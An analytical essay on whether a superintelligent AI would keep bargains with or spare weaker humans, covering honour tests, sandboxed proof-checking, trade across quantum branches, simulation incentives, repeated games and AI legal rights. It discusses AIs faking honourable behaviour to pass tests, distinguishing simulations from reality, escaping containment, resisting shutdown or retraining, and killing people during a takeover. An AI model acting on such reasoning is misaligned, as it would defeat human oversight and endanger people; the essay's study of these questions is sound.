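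It may also be easier to find or create an AI that keeps its promises than one that shares human values. *Honorable AI* proposes looking for an AI of about human ability that would keep its word even in extreme situations. People would offer it freedom and half the universe if it promised to leave them the other half and, for a thousand years, prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The AI would need to be honest and able to commit itself, but it would not need to share their values. Because it could not falsely say yes, an AI that preferred the deal to nothing would first make itself into an agent that would keep the promise, and then accept.

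The essay points out that this works only if fewer dishonourable AIs than honourable ones pass the test, which is difficult if honour is rare. Suppose one AI in a thousand is honourable, and a test passes 90% of the honourable AIs and only 1% of the others. About 8% of the AIs that pass will be honourable. For at least half of them to be honourable, the test could pass no more than about one in 1,100 of the dishonourable AIs.

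A test with the same error rates would be much more useful for creating an incentive. If it passed 90% of AIs that would pay and 1% of those that wouldn't, a selfish LDT agent would have a reason to pay anything up to almost 99%. It doesn't matter how many AIs were trustworthy to begin with, because the test changes what is in their interest. This works only if the AI knows how accurate the test is, and the test stays as accurate when an AI is trying to pass it. *Honorable AI* accepts that AIs will have a reason to pretend to be honourable if they suspect someone is looking for an honourable one.

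*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that an AI would develop anything like human honour, which it attributes to evolution in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. Even people often break promises to those who can no longer resist them, as European colonists broke some of their treaties with Native Americans. *Honorable AI* partly agrees. It suggests that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would probably not keep such a promise to aliens, but says it may be possible to find individuals who would.

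Another reply is that people may not need to understand the AI if they can check each of its actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the parties write their agreement in a formal language and the agent must supply a proof that each action respects it. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through it. The Airlock carries out an action only after checking that the proof is correct.

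In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit no more than €2,000 and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't supply a valid proof, so the booking fails without the Airlock having to detect the conflict of interest. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and pays it once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, so the family can't cheat the agency either.

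This arrangement suits unequal parties because finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one is easy. The stronger agent does the difficult part, and the arrangement's guarantees hold even if that agent is hostile. But they depend on the Airlock remaining outside the agent's reach, on accurate descriptions of what each action does, and on an agreement that matches what the parties want. A superintelligence might find a way out, as Soares would expect. If it didn't, people could benefit from its work without trusting it, but they still couldn't enforce a promise about what it would do once they let it go.

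### Dai and Yudkowsky on weaker players

Wei Dai responded to Soares's essay by recalling that Yudkowsky had once seemed more hopeful. About fifteen years earlier, Dai and Yudkowsky had discussed an essay by Dai about how smart players can lose. In the game they considered, some rounds are public and others aren't, and only the smart players can predict which. A smart player who thinks only of direct consequences will defect whenever nobody else will find out.

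Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would not defect in private rounds. If they were inclined to, the other players would foresee it, even without knowing which rounds were private, and would treat them accordingly. Knowing this, smart players would make cooperation the smart choice. They might still lose out if the other players couldn't simulate them and wrongly expected them to defect, but Yudkowsky didn't consider this their fault.

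Dai had replied that the belief would not be wrong. If the weaker players can't simulate a smart one, their choices don't depend on its decision, so it should defect in private. They will learn to expect this without any game theory, after meeting a few smart players who defect. Yudkowsky answered that they would never learn this if the smart players didn't defect. But he conceded that if some smart players followed CDT, and weaker players couldn't tell them from the rest, how others treated a smart player would depend on what they assumed about its kind, not on its own decision.

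When Dai brought up this old exchange, Yudkowsky first replied that he doubted he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to one another. He thought he would have said only that they coordinate well with one another, and not so well with people. Dai clarified that, applied to AI, the old argument seems to imply that people should be able to coordinate with an LDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperate by building the AI and it cooperates by treating them well. Yudkowsky answered that by a "dumb" player he had meant one that couldn't predict which rounds were private but could still simulate the others faithfully. He said he hadn't realised they were talking about humans, and apologised for the misunderstanding. Dai pointed out that the original essay's first paragraph mentioned humans, and that Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai personally.

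Whatever Yudkowsky meant at the time, he and Dai now agree that such a trade requires people to be able to predict whether the AI would reward them. Another participant thought that an AI would be glad to trade with people who could predict this reliably, but that acquiring the ability might be harder than aligning the AI directly. Dai didn't dispute this, and remembered Yudkowsky as too optimistic about people's ability to make such predictions.

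The earlier exchange doesn't settle whether weaker agents could rely on the record of strong agents in general. Suppose a weaker agent can't read the stronger one it faces, but has seen how another strong agent, chosen at random, behaved in a similar game, and copies that behaviour. If a fraction λ of strong agents use the same decision procedure as the one it faces, that agent's choice determines how all of that fraction behave. By the earlier calculation with the standard payoffs, the stronger agent has a reason to cooperate if λ is above one half. Strong agents that follow CDT make λ smaller. People deciding whether to release the first superintelligence would have no such record, and the behaviour of weaker AIs might be weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could stop it.

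## Whether a powerful agent would leave weaker ones a small share

Soares argues against people who hope to get half the universe by bargaining with an AI. Many who accept his argument still hope that an AI that had taken over would leave humanity one planet. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), keeping people alive would probably reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Most of this loss comes from delay. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of waiting puts about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range. If alien civilizations are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be up to one part in a hundred million per year.

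An AI might accept this cost because it cared slightly about people, whatever its decision theory. An AI that didn't care at all would need somebody to pay it. People on a conquered Earth would have nothing left to offer, so the payment would have to come from elsewhere. There are three main candidates:

| Who pays | In what | Why the AI might expect payment |
|---|---|---|
| People in other branches of history who built an aligned AI | Resources in their own branch, spent on the AI's goals | They can work out which AIs would spare people, and pay only those |
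| Beings who run a simulation that contains the AI | Planets outside the simulation | The AI can't tell whether it is in such a simulation |
| Distant agents who reason like the AI | Help for the AI's goals where they live | The AI's own generosity is evidence of theirs |

### Half the universe and a billionth of it

Incentives from outsiders would be unnecessary if the AI had its own reason to reward the people who released it. By the earlier calculation, it should give them a share s if the chance that they would have caught a treacherous AI is greater than s. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so even a tiny chance would seem to be enough to justify leaving them one.

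Soares replies that a superintelligence could become confident enough to put the probability that people's decision depended on what it would do at only 10⁻²⁴. That takes about as much evidence as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses. The AI could study human brains with the resources of a star, and it could see that its inspectors had looked in the wrong place. However, the 80 pieces of evidence would have to be independent, and if somebody had tampered with the AI's memories, all 80 could be wrong at once.

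Soares also considers a plan in which people use their half of the universe to reward the AI. They run many copies of it, so that it can't tell whether it is the original, and reward the copies that are generous. Suppose the rewards add up to 1% of the universe. The AI ends up with 100% of the universe if it gives nothing away and 51% (50% + 1%) if it gives away half, so it keeps everything.

Asking the AI for a smaller share doesn't make this plan work. If it gives people a billionth of its universe and they return the same proportion, a fiftieth of the gift, it still loses 0.98 billionths. People who own only what the AI gave them can't return more than they received, so the AI can never gain from the gift. But suppose someone with a universe of their own gives the AI 1% of it in exchange. If the AI starts with one universe, it ends up with 0.51 if it has to give away half, but almost 1.01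 if it has to give away only a billionth. In the second case, even two billionths in exchange would leave it better off.

One reader of Soares's essay accepted its case against large shares but not against tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on people, which leaves open whether it would spend a tiny one. The AI's certainty about its human inspectors doesn't settle that question either, because others, not the inspectors, would compensate it for leaving a share.

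### Trade with branches where people succeeded

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into equally real branches. In some, people may build an aligned AI, while in others a misaligned AI takes over. People with an aligned AI could spend some of their resources on the goals of the misaligned AIs in other branches, provided that those AIs spared the people there.

This proposal supplies the dependence that Soares found missing between people and a confined AI. The survivors would have superintelligent help, so they could work out how a misaligned AI would behave, perhaps by simulating it. But the AI must also care about what happens in other branches and follow something like LDT. A CDT agent would see no way for its choice to affect a branch it can't reach.

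Let p be the weight of the branches where people succeed and 1 − p the weight of those where the AI wins. The AI gives up a share s of its branches, and the survivors spend a share t of theirs on its goals. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount gains if

pt > (1 − p)s.

If s is a billionth and p is 1%, the survivors have to spend about one ten-millionth of what they own. If p is also only about a billionth, they have to spend nearly everything. If s is one half, even spending everything makes the trade worthwhile only when p is above one third.

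Soares suspects that p is tiny. If success required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors would struggle to buy the other branches a single star. A person could still give humanity an even chance of success, because they might not know whether alignment is easy or hard, even though nearly all branches turn out the same way in either case.

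Matolcsi replied that the payers could come from branches that split off much earlier, even 200 years ago. Soares agreed that success becomes more likely the earlier the split, because chance events affect who is born, but he saw a trade-off. Survivors from a recent split would care most about the people who died, but there would be hardly any of them. An earlier split would leave more survivors, who would have far more lost populations to save.

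Matolcsi and another participant also argued that such a small p is hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. If one researcher's career reduces the risk by one in ten billion, the few chance events that led to that researcher's birth change the odds by far more than one part in 4 × 10²². Soares answered that the figure marked the point at which survivors could no longer obtain a star, and he was unsure how many lucky events people alive now would need.

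Another difficulty is that the survivors wouldn't know what the AIs in other branches wanted. Some might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes that the survivors divide the resources they give up among the goals, in proportion to how often AIs with each goal arise. If there are a hundred equally common goals, each AI wins a hundredth of the lost branches and gets a hundredth of the resources, so the result of the calculation doesn't change.

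The survivors might also decide not to keep the bargain, since they are already safe and would be giving up several planets to save one. Matolcsi promises to keep it anyway if he is among them. A reader compared this to a child's vow to spend all their adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise of one part in a hundred million. The bargain benefits the survivors only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know which branch they will end up in, so they have to be updateless too, unless they care about people in other branches for their own sake.

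### Simulators who reward kindness

Someone who simulates the AI and rewards it for kindness doesn't need it to follow LDT. If the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, it can expect kindness to cause a reward, so sparing people may also be the best choice under CDT. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a similar possibility "anthropic capture". According to Habdank's (2026) summary in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, an AI with modest goals may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward if it thinks it is quite likely to be in a simulation.

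In Matolcsi's version, the people who survive run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch how it treats its humans. If it binds itself to leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a computer to run on. Matolcsi intends even that outcome to be better than never having existed, so that the arrangement isn't a threat.

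Suppose the AI values all real planets equally and thinks it is in such a simulation with probability σ. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in the simulation and loses one if it isn't, so it should spare them if 10σ > 1 − σ, or σ > 1/11.

Soares argues that an AI could tell when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. It could test this by solving problems that require enormous computation, or by checking whether a stock market reacted realistically to superintelligent trades. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool it, but thinks a civilization with the resources of many galaxies could fool a young AI. The AI must also bind itself before it tests where it is. It can then expand into space and grow more confident that its world is real, but by then it can't go back on its commitment. A young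 AI may find it hard to bind itself this way, since ensuring that its smarter successors keep a commitment is itself an alignment problem.

The AI also has to guess what its simulators want. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who might be in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. Habdank concludes that the effect of believing one is in a simulation depends on the simulation's purpose. He proposes teaching AIs that an outside optimizer runs the world to produce training data from human lives, and would shut it down, AIs included, if people stopped being useful. Habdank offers this as a hypothesis to test, and grants that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive to it.

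Matolcsi thinks an AI could reach a kind answer without such teaching, because the beings most likely to simulate this moment on Earth are Earth's descendants, and many people would want to save their counterparts. But those descendants could also be AIs that won. One reader pointed out that such an AI could run its own simulations and reward younger AIs for ignoring people. If AIs win more often than people do, they have the resources to run more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the rewards take more resources than the simulations, and that some people would give up much more than a planet to save Earth. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) mentions a more worrying possibility, which it labels speculative, that some AIs might help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them.

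Running more simulations makes little difference to an LDT agent that adds up what it gets across all worlds. A million simulations that give it ten planets each are worth the same to it as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi agrees, but wants many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons differently and responds to the odds that it is in a simulation. For an LDT agent, the proposal therefore amounts to trade between branches, and whether it works again depends on how often people win and how much they are willing to give.

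### Distant agents who reason alike

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends Hofstadter's superrationality to a universe, or set of universes, with many agents that think alike about cooperation. An agent that helps the others' goals when this takes little away from its own gets evidence that they are doing the same for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, and does not list it among the centre's current research priorities.

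An agent can have a reason to help someone who can't help it in return. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who reason alike, each of whom can give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody knows their position. A player who gives can infer that the previous player probably gave too, so each expects about $5 from giving and $2 from keeping. Similarly, a civilization that meets a much weaker one may itself be weaker than others it hasn't met, and those others may face the same choice about whether to help it.

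This reasoning can fail if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody behind them, so they keep the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line, unless the players are updateless. An AI that knew it was the most powerful agent anywhere would be in the first player's position, but it couldn't learn that just by conquering Earth.

Even a very weak link between the agents can be enough if helping takes few resources. Suppose that sparing people means giving up a billionth of a universe, and that the AI would gain a thousandth of a universe if distant agents helped its goals. It should spare people if doing so raises the probability of that help by at least one in a million. But its link with agents whose values differ from its own may be even weaker than that.

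It is also unclear why people should be the ones who benefit. According to Oesterheld, an agent can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because this rule would never exclude the agent itself. Most people have probably never considered cooperating on these grounds. The AI would then have a reason to spare them only if distant cooperators wanted it to and it knew or guessed this. Soares doubts that such agents would devote many resources to people when they could want so many other things.

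Soares considers ordinary trade more likely. The AI could scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. This requires no unusual decision theory, but the buyers might not be kind. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew an argument that surviving civilizations couldn't simulate the right AIs accurately enough to trade with them. He also accepted that a non-negligible share of aliens might save people because of an agreement rather than on a whim, but still expected the result to be more strange than pleasant.

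### Choosing before knowing which agent one is

Another reader of Soares's essay hoped that a complete version of updateless decision theory (UDT) would lead a powerful agent to spare weaker ones even if no outside party offered it anything in return. A fully updateless agent might follow the policy that looked best before it knew which agent it was. Since it could have turned out to be a weak agent, it would have wanted strong agents to spare weak ones.

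An example from Oesterheld shows how agents can find an agreement attractive when they don't yet know which of them it will favour. Two agents will each control part of the output of a cake machine, which will make only strawberry or only vanilla. One agent values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can send one unit of cake to itself or 1.2 units to the other. If each keeps its own, they get 2 when the machine makes their favourite flavour and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.5 if both flavours are equally likely. If they agree to send all the cake to whoever likes it more, each gets 4.4 or nothing, for an average of 2.2. If they then learn that the cake is vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to break the agreement, but will keep it if it is updateless.

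Suppose an agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out to be human and will otherwise be the AI. A policy of sparing people would cost the AI a billionth of what the whole universe is worth to it. The agent should choose that policy if people's survival is worth more than about a thousandth of what the universe is worth to the AI. But there is no agreed scale for comparing these values. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a hundred doesn't change what that agent would choose, but it can change which policy has the higher total when the two agents' utilities are added together.

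The cake lovers also know what they want when they make their agreement, and each expects to gain from it. An AI that already wants paperclips has no such reason to adopt the viewpoint of an agent that might have wanted something else. Paul Christiano thinks it is obvious that an agent should commit to something like UDT from now on, if it can, but he doesn't think it is obvious that the agent should reason from an earlier state of knowledge. If it does, it could go back to its first coherent beliefs, or to a point where it didn't know its own values or even basic arithmetic. UDT as it stands doesn't require the AI to go back so far that it doesn't know its own identity.

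Competition might favour agents that leave weaker ones a small share, but an AI that had already taken over would face no competitors on Earth. One participant concluded that people would have to work out a decision theory that supports such sharing themselves, and build AIs that followed it from the start.

### When a small incentive is too small

Redwood Research guesses that, after a takeover, there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that this motive both exists and is strong enough to stop the AI's industrial expansion from killing them. These figures include AIs that simply care a little about people. A commenter guessed that the chance of any such motive is no more than 10–15%, with about 1% for trade with other branches and 5–10% for trade with aliens.

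A small motive to leave weaker agents a share might not be enough. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get around to something that mattered so little to it, as large organizations often neglect their smallest priorities.

It would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself. If killing many of them raised the AI's chance of winning the universe by one in a million, the AI would gain a thousand times as much from that as from saving the billionth of the universe needed to keep them alive. Matolcsi suggests reducing the AI's reward for each person it killed, but admits that this would hardly matter to an AI in a hurry to win. Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of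 killing everyone.

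## Repeated dealings, law and mutual gain

Most cooperation between people requires no unusual decision theory, because people expect to deal with each other again. Even a selfish follower of CDT has a reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting now can cause the other player to defect later.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both players cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on they always defect. With the standard payoffs:

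1. A player who always cooperates expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ).
2. A player who defects gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation and P for joint defection. The same formula applies if the game is certain to continue and δ instead measures patience, meaning how much a player values a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now. Each player must meet the condition with its own payoffs, but the two don't have to be equally intelligent or have equal stakes.

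A gap in capability can still break this kind of cooperation. If the weaker agent notices each defection with probability d, the stronger one needs a δ of at least 1/(1 + d). That is about 0.91 if the weaker agent notices one defection in ten, and 0.99 if it notices one in a hundred. Weak punishment has a similar effect. If the stronger agent would still get 1.9 per round after cooperation broke down, it needs a δ of at least about 0.91. If it would get 2 or more, no amount of patience is enough.

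The outlook for cooperation is worst when one defection can end the game. Suppose the stronger agent can spend a round fighting, get nothing in that round, and then collect 2.5 in every later round with the weaker agent gone. Attacking is worth 2.5δ/(1 − δ) and peace is worth 2/(1 − δ), so the stronger agent should attack if δ is above 80%. Patience supports cooperation in the ordinary repeated game, but in this one it makes attacking more attractive.

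### How clever players can lose

Being cleverer can also make a player worse off in repeated games. Wei Dai gave an example in the essay that prompted the exchange with Yudkowsky described earlier. In each round, a large population splits at random into pairs, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −10, 3 |
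| Player defects | 3, −10 | 0, 0 |

The same two players rarely meet twice, so punishment depends on a public record. Everyone starts with a good reputation and loses it by defecting against someone who has a good reputation. Players cooperate with those who have a good reputation and defect against everyone else.

Now suppose that half of all games, chosen apparently at random, go unrecorded. A player who defects gains 1 at once, but half the time also loses their good reputation, and with it 2 in every later round. Ordinary players therefore still cooperate if δ is at least one half.

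However, some players can see the pattern in the apparently random choice and predict which games will stay hidden, and everyone knows who these players are.

1. A clever player defects in every hidden game, because it gets 3 instead of 2 at no risk.
2. An ordinary player who cooperates with a clever one gets 2 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −4. Defecting would bring 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5.
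3. Defecting therefore gains the ordinary player 5.5 at once. Half the time it goes on the record and costs at most 2 in each later round. It is worthwhile whenever δ is below 11/13, or about 85%.
4. Ordinary players do better to treat every clever player as having a bad name from the start. The clever ones defect in return, and both get 0.

If a tenth of the players are clever and δ is 70%, ordinary players average 1.8 per game, because they still cooperate with one another. Clever players average at most 0.1. Everyone would average 2 if nobody could foresee the hidden games. When δ is above 85%, an ordinary player may keep cooperating with clever players to protect their own reputation, but ordinary players would all gain by agreeing to shun the clever ones.

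As in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the clever players lose because others can foresee how they will use what they know. They would do better if they could give up their foresight, or if fewer games were off the record. If fewer than one game in six were off the record, ordinary players would gain from a policy of cooperating with them. But shunning hurts the clever players only because they need willing partners, and a player who could take the 2 without a partner's consent would have no reason to care about its reputation.

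### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Experiments on people suggest that intelligence helps cooperation when the future matters and may hinder it when it doesn't. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested university students on abstract reasoning and sorted many of them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how they had been sorted. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part. In the main version, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each round. Joint cooperation paid each player 48 units and joint defection 25, while a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12.

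Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the others. Members of the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, and these small lapses added up. In mixed groups, cooperation rose among both kinds of player and their earnings converged, so the higher scorers do not seem to have exploited the lower scorers.

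With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least 8%. But when Proto and colleagues lowered that chance from 75% to 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one high-scoring session. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so players have to coordinate on the better one. The result also suggests that the higher scorers had no general inclination to cooperate.

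*Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) used the same payoffs and the same 75% chance of continuing, but sorted 256 people into quarters by how consistently they had made 25 choices about dividing money between two risky accounts. Each person played 30 repeated games with others from the same quarter. The most consistent quarter and the rest cooperated at about the same rate at the start of the session, but by the end the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80% of the time and the rest about 50%.

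The researchers estimated which strategy each player was following and how often the player failed to carry it out. In the second half of the session, the most consistent quarter of players chose actions ruled out by their own strategy about 2% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest. Earlier work had linked intelligence mainly to a different mistake, losing track of what the other player's last move called for. Players using a strategy such as tit-for-tat must avoid both mistakes, since either can start retaliation that nobody intended.

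These experiments mostly paired players of similar ability. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, came closer to the case of unequal agents. They randomly paired 100 people for the same prisoner's dilemma and showed some of them their own test score and their partner's approximate score. When players saw that they had the higher score, their odds of opening with cooperation fell by almost 80%, or about 12 percentage points, and the effect was larger when the gap was wider. Their lower-scoring partners changed their behaviour less and earned about 2.3 units less in the opening round, while the higher scorers gained nothing significant from their distrust.

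Lambrecht and colleagues also tested a game in which two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each worth 48 to one player and 25 to the other. Players who knew they had the higher score insisted more often on the outcome they preferred. Pairs then failed to agree more often, so the higher-scoring players didn't get their preferred outcome any more often.

More intelligent people may cooperate less in a game played only once. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, make a single anonymous choice in separate rooms. Of those with intelligence scores at or below the median, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. An IQ 15 points higher went with roughly half the odds of cooperating. They suggest that more intelligent people better understand that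 nobody will find out what they did. But the sample was small. An earlier experiment also found that more intelligent players cooperated more when they moved first and their partner then responded, although this effect was no longer significant after a correction for attitudes to risk.

If the pattern holds, it is what one would expect from players who become better at following their incentives. It is not evidence that greater intelligence leads people to superrational cooperation. The gap between two students is also tiny compared with that between a person and a superintelligence, and no student could take a partner's winnings by force.

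### Legal rights for AI systems

Law supports cooperation between people of very unequal ability, partly by holding them liable for breaking promises. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether law could do the same between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. They consider AI that can plan over long periods and do most valuable work at least as well as people, but is only moderately powerful, so either side might win a conflict.

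Under present law, such an AI belongs to a company. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that extends the model, gives its payoffs as follows, with people's first:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
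| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

For people, attacking means shutting the AI down or forcibly retraining it. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. If the two could play repeatedly, a discount factor δ of one half would be enough to sustain peace. But a successful attack permanently disempowers the loser, who then cannot punish the attacker in a later round.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the obvious legal remedies fail. Threatening to punish a badly behaved AI adds little if it already expects people to shut it down. An AI would find a right not to be shut down hard to trust, since people could withdraw it as AI became more capable. Such a right would also benefit the AI only at people's expense. A contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other would fail too, because after a breach the wronged side would no longer exist to sue.

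They propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then cure a cancer in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because neither side's survival would depend on it. Every trade leaves both sides better off, and a long series could be worth far more than anything either could seize. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

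In the table, trade has to raise the value of peace above 5,000 for each side. Even then, attacking remains the best reply to an attack. If peace is worth 6,000 and nothing else changes, each side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. Large gains from trade can therefore make peace the better choice even when each side thinks the other will probably attack, provided that attacking would forfeit those gains.

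*From Conflict to Coexistence* examines how much the two sides must depend on each other for peace to be an equilibrium. In its illustrative numbers, moderate economic ties give the AI 3,500 from peace and 4,000 from attacking peaceful people. The AI still attacks, and people, who would have preferred peace, foresee this and attack too. With deep ties, the AI gets 4,000 from peace and 3,000 from attacking, so peace becomes an equilibrium. This second case depends on the AI needing human labour to maintain and expand its data centres.

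### When plunder pays less than trade

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts, but Thompson asks what would restrain a superintelligent AI that no government could punish. In the earlier example, such an AI wants zinc that people own. Thompson considers three situations, each worse for people than the last.

In the first, people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that steals less. The local AI may then take only part of the zinc, so as not to drive them away. In the second, there is nowhere to go, but people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each period by taking a moderate share, and s what it gets in later periods after taking everything. In both situations, the AI holds back if

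δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This condition has the same form as the one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the AI needs a δ of at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. But this restraint is still taxation with nothing given in return, and Thompson accepts that the same logic would apply to a slave-owner.

The third situation gives the AI only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing no more than they need to survive, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay in advance. If trading is worth 8 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values a slightly delayed payoff at least three quarters as much as an immediate one. Thompson takes this idea from a study of how communities in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. On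 this account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave and happen to face an impatient one.

### An AI that no longer needs people

All three situations assume that the AI wants something people will go on producing. If it learns to run the mines itself, then s, what it gets after taking everything, rises. If s goes from 1 to 3 in the example above, the AI holds back only if δ is at least 86%. Once s exceeds T, it takes everything however patient it is. A patient AI would also be more willing to accept the initial losses from replacing people, as in the earlier example where one round of fighting brought higher payoffs from then on.

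Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, replies that comparative advantage could keep people useful even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can solve 100 research problems or make 10 kilograms of zinc, while a person can solve one problem or make one kilogram. For each kilogram of zinc it makes, the AI solves 10 fewer problems, while the person solves only one fewer. If the AI solves two problems for the person in exchange for each kilogram, both gain.

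This shows that trading with people is better for the AI than leaving them idle, but not that it is better than replacing them. If the land and energy that keep a person alive for an hour could instead run another copy of the AI, seizing those resources would produce 10 kilograms of zinc rather than one. Comparative advantage protects people only while the AI's time is scarcer than the resources they use, or while something prevents the AI from taking those resources.

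Courts could enforce agreements between people and an AI, but only while they can still compel the AI to comply. An AI that could defeat the police could ignore a judgment against it. It might still honour contracts with AI systems of similar strength, but not with people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems could use their new rights to gain power, though they expect the rights to reduce the danger overall. Their argument is strongest while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

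Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might do them great harm through side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they might still have nothing to pay with. If the AI wants nothing that people make, they can offer only land, energy and materials, which it could take.

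The prospect of such an AI could also undermine cooperation beforehand. When both players know which round will be the last, they both defect in it, because neither can be punished afterward. That leaves no reward for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If people and an AI both know when it will stop needing them, people have a reason to attack before that date, and the AI has a reason to expect an attack. Uncertainty about the date weakens this argument, because each side may hope for many more profitable rounds.

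An LDT agent might be able to solve the last-round problem even though a CDT agent couldn't. It could treat people well even after it stopped needing them, if they would otherwise have refused to trade with it from the start. But, as with the decision to release an AI, their decision to trade would have to depend on what it would do later. Years of honest dealing would be poor evidence of that, since an AI that planned to betray them would have had the same reasons to deal honestly while it still needed them.

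## What a fuller decision theory would have to supply

People might trade with an AI only because they expect it to treat them well after it stops needing them. An AI that followed LDT would ask what those people would have done if its decision procedure had chosen betrayal. Nobody has a general method for answering such questions, which suppose that a procedure gives an output it does not actually give. Existing theories don't explain three other things that matter when agents are unequal: how to form beliefs about calculations too long to finish, how two agents can model each other when neither is large enough to contain the other, and how a promise can survive changes in the agent that made it.

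### Acts that an agent will not take

A theory of logical counterfactuals has to take an agent's program, a description of its surroundings and an act that the program won't produce, and derive what would have happened if the agent had acted that way. The standard test is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents as two short programs.

An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. It should take the $10, but if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

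1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

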